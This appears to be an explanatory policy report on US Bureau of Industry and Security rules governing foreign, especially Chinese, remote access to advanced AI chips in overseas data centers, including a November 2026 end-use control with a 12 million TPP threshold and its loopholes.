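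The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). Under the opinion, a foreign customer who ran a program on an American server without downloading it received no export of software. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, counted it as the third in a series of opinions that began in 2009.

This reading is natural for a law about moving goods, since the chip stays where it is. It became a serious gap only when large clusters of chips became the scarce input for AI. A developer that rents 10,000 chips for six months gets nearly all the benefits of owning them for that time.

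### How the 2024 program reached tenants anyway

The 2009 opinion contains an exception that matters for the Data Center VEU program. The enquirer asked about a licence exception for computers that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines in person or over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that this restriction, or a similar licence condition, would still apply after the computer reached a cloud provider, even though the provider's service was outside the EAR.

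BIS could therefore regulate rented computing power by attaching conditions to the hardware, and it did so in October 2024. An approved operator had to list its customers and describe what each one used. It could also have to promise not to supply countries or entities of concern above a set amount. BIS did not mention the 2009 opinion in the Federal Register preamble (2024), so the connection between the opinion and the 2024 rule is an inference, but the legal method is the same.

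The weakness was that these conditions bound only operators that had accepted them. A strict approval letter could even have led Chinese customers to use less regulated competitors, such as a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

Another problem, which BIS had recognised in 2009, is that cloud software moves work between machines automatically, so a provider may be unable to tell which customer is using which computer. BIS accepted then that the restriction on foreign nationals did not apply in that situation. The example condition of October 2024 largely avoids this problem because it limits the total computing power a customer receives rather than its access to particular machines.

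### What an operator can find out

An operator knows who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips each account has, and where its users log in from. It can look up a customer's directors and shareholders. It can monitor power use and network traffic for signs of a long training run, as G42 says it does. But unless the operator runs the customer's software itself, it may have to rely on the customer's description of the work.

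A Chinese developer can hide its use of an approved site by setting up a shell company, as the Beijing developer does in the invented case of Marsa Cloud, or by renting through a reseller. The operator then sees only the reseller, perhaps a respectable cloud company in Dubai, as one large customer, and only the reseller knows who is using the chips. The 2024 rule called for a list of "current customers" but did not specify whether that included those customers' own customers.

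Splitting an order between accounts is cruder but can work well when the rule sets a numerical limit. Marsa's Beijing customer did this through two Singapore firms. It could have made the link harder to spot by having the second firm rent its 400 chips from a different operator, because operators don't see their competitors' customer lists. BIS would have received the lists of all approved operators and could have compared them, but it would not have received lists from operators outside the program.

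Customer checks probably make large-scale evasion slower and more expensive, even where they fail to identify a customer's owner. A shell company needs a bank account and a plausible business, and a reseller takes a share of the money. A developer that spreads its work over many small accounts may struggle to train one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly.

### What a chip can record

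A chip has no access to the contract or the company register. Its firmware could in principle record how heavily the chip is used, how long a job lasts and which other chips it exchanges data with, and could sign those records so that the operator could not alter them.

| Question | Operator | Chip and firmware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who ultimately owns the tenant? | Sometimes, from company records | No |
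| How much computing power does the tenant have? | Yes, for each account | Only how many chips are working together |
| Is the tenant training a large model? | Perhaps, from power use and traffic | Perhaps, from the pattern and length of the work |
| Could a dishonest operator falsify the answer? | Easily | With difficulty, if the chip protects its keys |

A manufacturer could try to make the chip accept only jobs that carry an approved customer's digital signature. But somebody would still have to decide which customers to approve, and a shell company that could fool Marsa's sales staff could probably fool whoever makes that decision.

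Hardware is more useful for limiting what any tenant can do. BIS described one such limit in October 2023, which would have confined chips to groups of up to 256. A group of 256 H100s has a TPP of about 4.05 million. The limit would have applied to Marsa's oil company and banks as well as to the Beijing owner. Customer checks let an operator treat tenants differently, but the operator will sometimes misjudge a tenant.

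### The rule of November 2026

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and extended the duty to check tenants far beyond approved companies. It did this by adding an *end-use control*, a licence requirement that depends on what someone will do with the goods, rather than by declaring that renting out computing power is an export.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP.

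The control also covers chips already installed. Under the EAR, a new use within the same country can count as an in-country transfer, even if the chip does not move. BIS wrote that if a data center later starts serving such customers on a significant scale, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this includes parties who had no role in the original purchase. The usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of American content does not apply.

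BIS reviews these applications case by case, with no general presumption of denial. In January 2026 it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' own data centers outside China. A Chinese developer may therefore have a better chance of renting a large cluster in Dubai than buying one there.

### How much 12 million TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center could supply 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence under this control. If the chips are in servers of eight, the 95th server would exceed the threshold. For the older A100, with a TPP of 4,992, the limit is 2,403 chips.

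This is small by industry standards. Megaspeed alone bought more than 136,000 chips. Running continuously at their full 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take over four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Biden administration had wanted to control model weights. Real training runs are slower. But the same chips could train a smaller model or run a finished one for many users, and BIS wrote that it was concerned about both training and running advanced models.

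The two Singapore firms' 800 chips at Marsa total about 12.7 million TPP. Either firm alone would be well below the threshold, but together they would exceed it, so Marsa would need a licence to keep serving both.

It is less clear whether BIS counts unrelated Chinese customers together or separately. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing power supplied to "companies" from the listed countries, while the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity". Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the limit if BIS adds them together, but would be far below it if BIS counts each company separately.

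The threshold also applies across *linked data centers*, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot put 700 H100s in each of two linked data centers and count them separately. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

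A customer can still spread its orders across unrelated operators. Five unrelated data centers could each rent 700 H100s to companies with the same Beijing owner. That owner would have the use of 3,500 chips, with about 11.1 million TPP at each site. It would struggle to train a single large model on them, but it could easily run five copies of such a model.

### Exceptions and existing customers

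The control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show someone. BIS explained that systems such as those used by online shops and social media companies do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception exempts a large and mostly harmless business, but its limits may be hard to enforce because recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models. A social media company with a legitimate need for 5,000 H100s could use some of them to train a chatbot at night, and the data center operator would have to detect this. Signed records from the chips might help, if the two kinds of work look different enough.

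Data centers that already supplied significant computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions". This threat, like the power to revoke a VEU approval, works best on operators that expect to keep buying chips.

### Licences for five more countries

To address diversion, the second part of the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the tenants will be. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

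Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster writes that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must submit the reports.

The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so it should not release an American company from the separate control on tenants. Microsoft could receive chips for its own data center in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one to rent 1,000 H100s there to a company from Beijing.

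BIS also wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system, or action against the companies involved. In 2024 officials had hoped to exchange chips for promises from host governments. The new rule adds a threat that also applies to governments that made no promises.

### Still a duty on the operator

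The rule continues the facility-based approach but takes only one element from the 2024 program. BIS had planned to write conditions into individual letters, and one of its examples was a condition about "prohibited thresholds". The rule turns that condition into a published number for operators worldwide. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including anyone who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. The control also covers "direct or indirect" access, so it should not be an excuse that the tenant was only a reseller.

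BIS did not mention guards, access logs, staff checks or inspections in its summary of the rule. An operator with no large Chinese customers could fully comply and still have poor security. An operator that applies for a licence might face security conditions, since BIS can write them into any licence.

The rule also closes a gap that BIS created in July 2026, when it dropped the licence requirement for G42 and other approved companies in the UAE. BIS kept its general bans on particular uses, and the new control is in the same part of the EAR as those bans, so G42 would probably need a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company. The same would apply to a Data Center VEU, because the 2024 program forbade approved operators from using their chips for anything restricted in that part.

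The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called its control on remote access a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for Chinese companies that acquire chips abroad. It wrote in its press release that it was aligning the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments. BIS did not explain in its summary or the press release why it placed the duty on operators instead of requiring controls built into chips. The most likely reason is that only an organisation can find out who owns a customer.

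The Treasury Department's role in writing the rule may also have mattered, since its sanctions already depend on banks and other companies checking who their customers are. BIS had warned in 2009 that cloud providers might need a Treasury licence to serve certain countries or people, even where the EAR did not apply. Treasury officials would have found it natural to require similar customer checks at data centers, though none has said so publicly.

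According to Wiley, the rule materially narrows the 2009 position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. Renting out smaller amounts of computing power is still outside the control. Servers that never leave the United States also appear to be outside it, since the control applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries.

### First reactions

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule on the day BIS released it. He said it showed America was serious about closing loopholes China had exploited for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He added that the most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule is less strict than his statement suggests, because BIS can approve large rentals and Chinese companies need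 no approval for small ones.

Other members of Congress want a law. The House has passed a bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. Lawler argued that controlling only physical exports lets China "access our tech through the cloud". His bill would regulate remote access directly, whereas BIS regulated it through controls on the hardware. A law would also be harder for a later administration to undo.

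Some early criticism concerned who wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This could matter because BIS will presumably have to interpret the threshold and process the applications. ABC News reports open tension between the departments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the previous week that Commerce was late in restricting NVIDIA's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump acknowledged the disagreement.

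The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS tried to punish such a project, the operator could argue that it had relied on the agency's own 2009 opinion.

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster recommends that they address the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power across sites. The deadline for existing services is four weeks later, so some operators may have to apply for a licence or drop their Chinese customers before they know whether BIS will change the threshold or the counting method.
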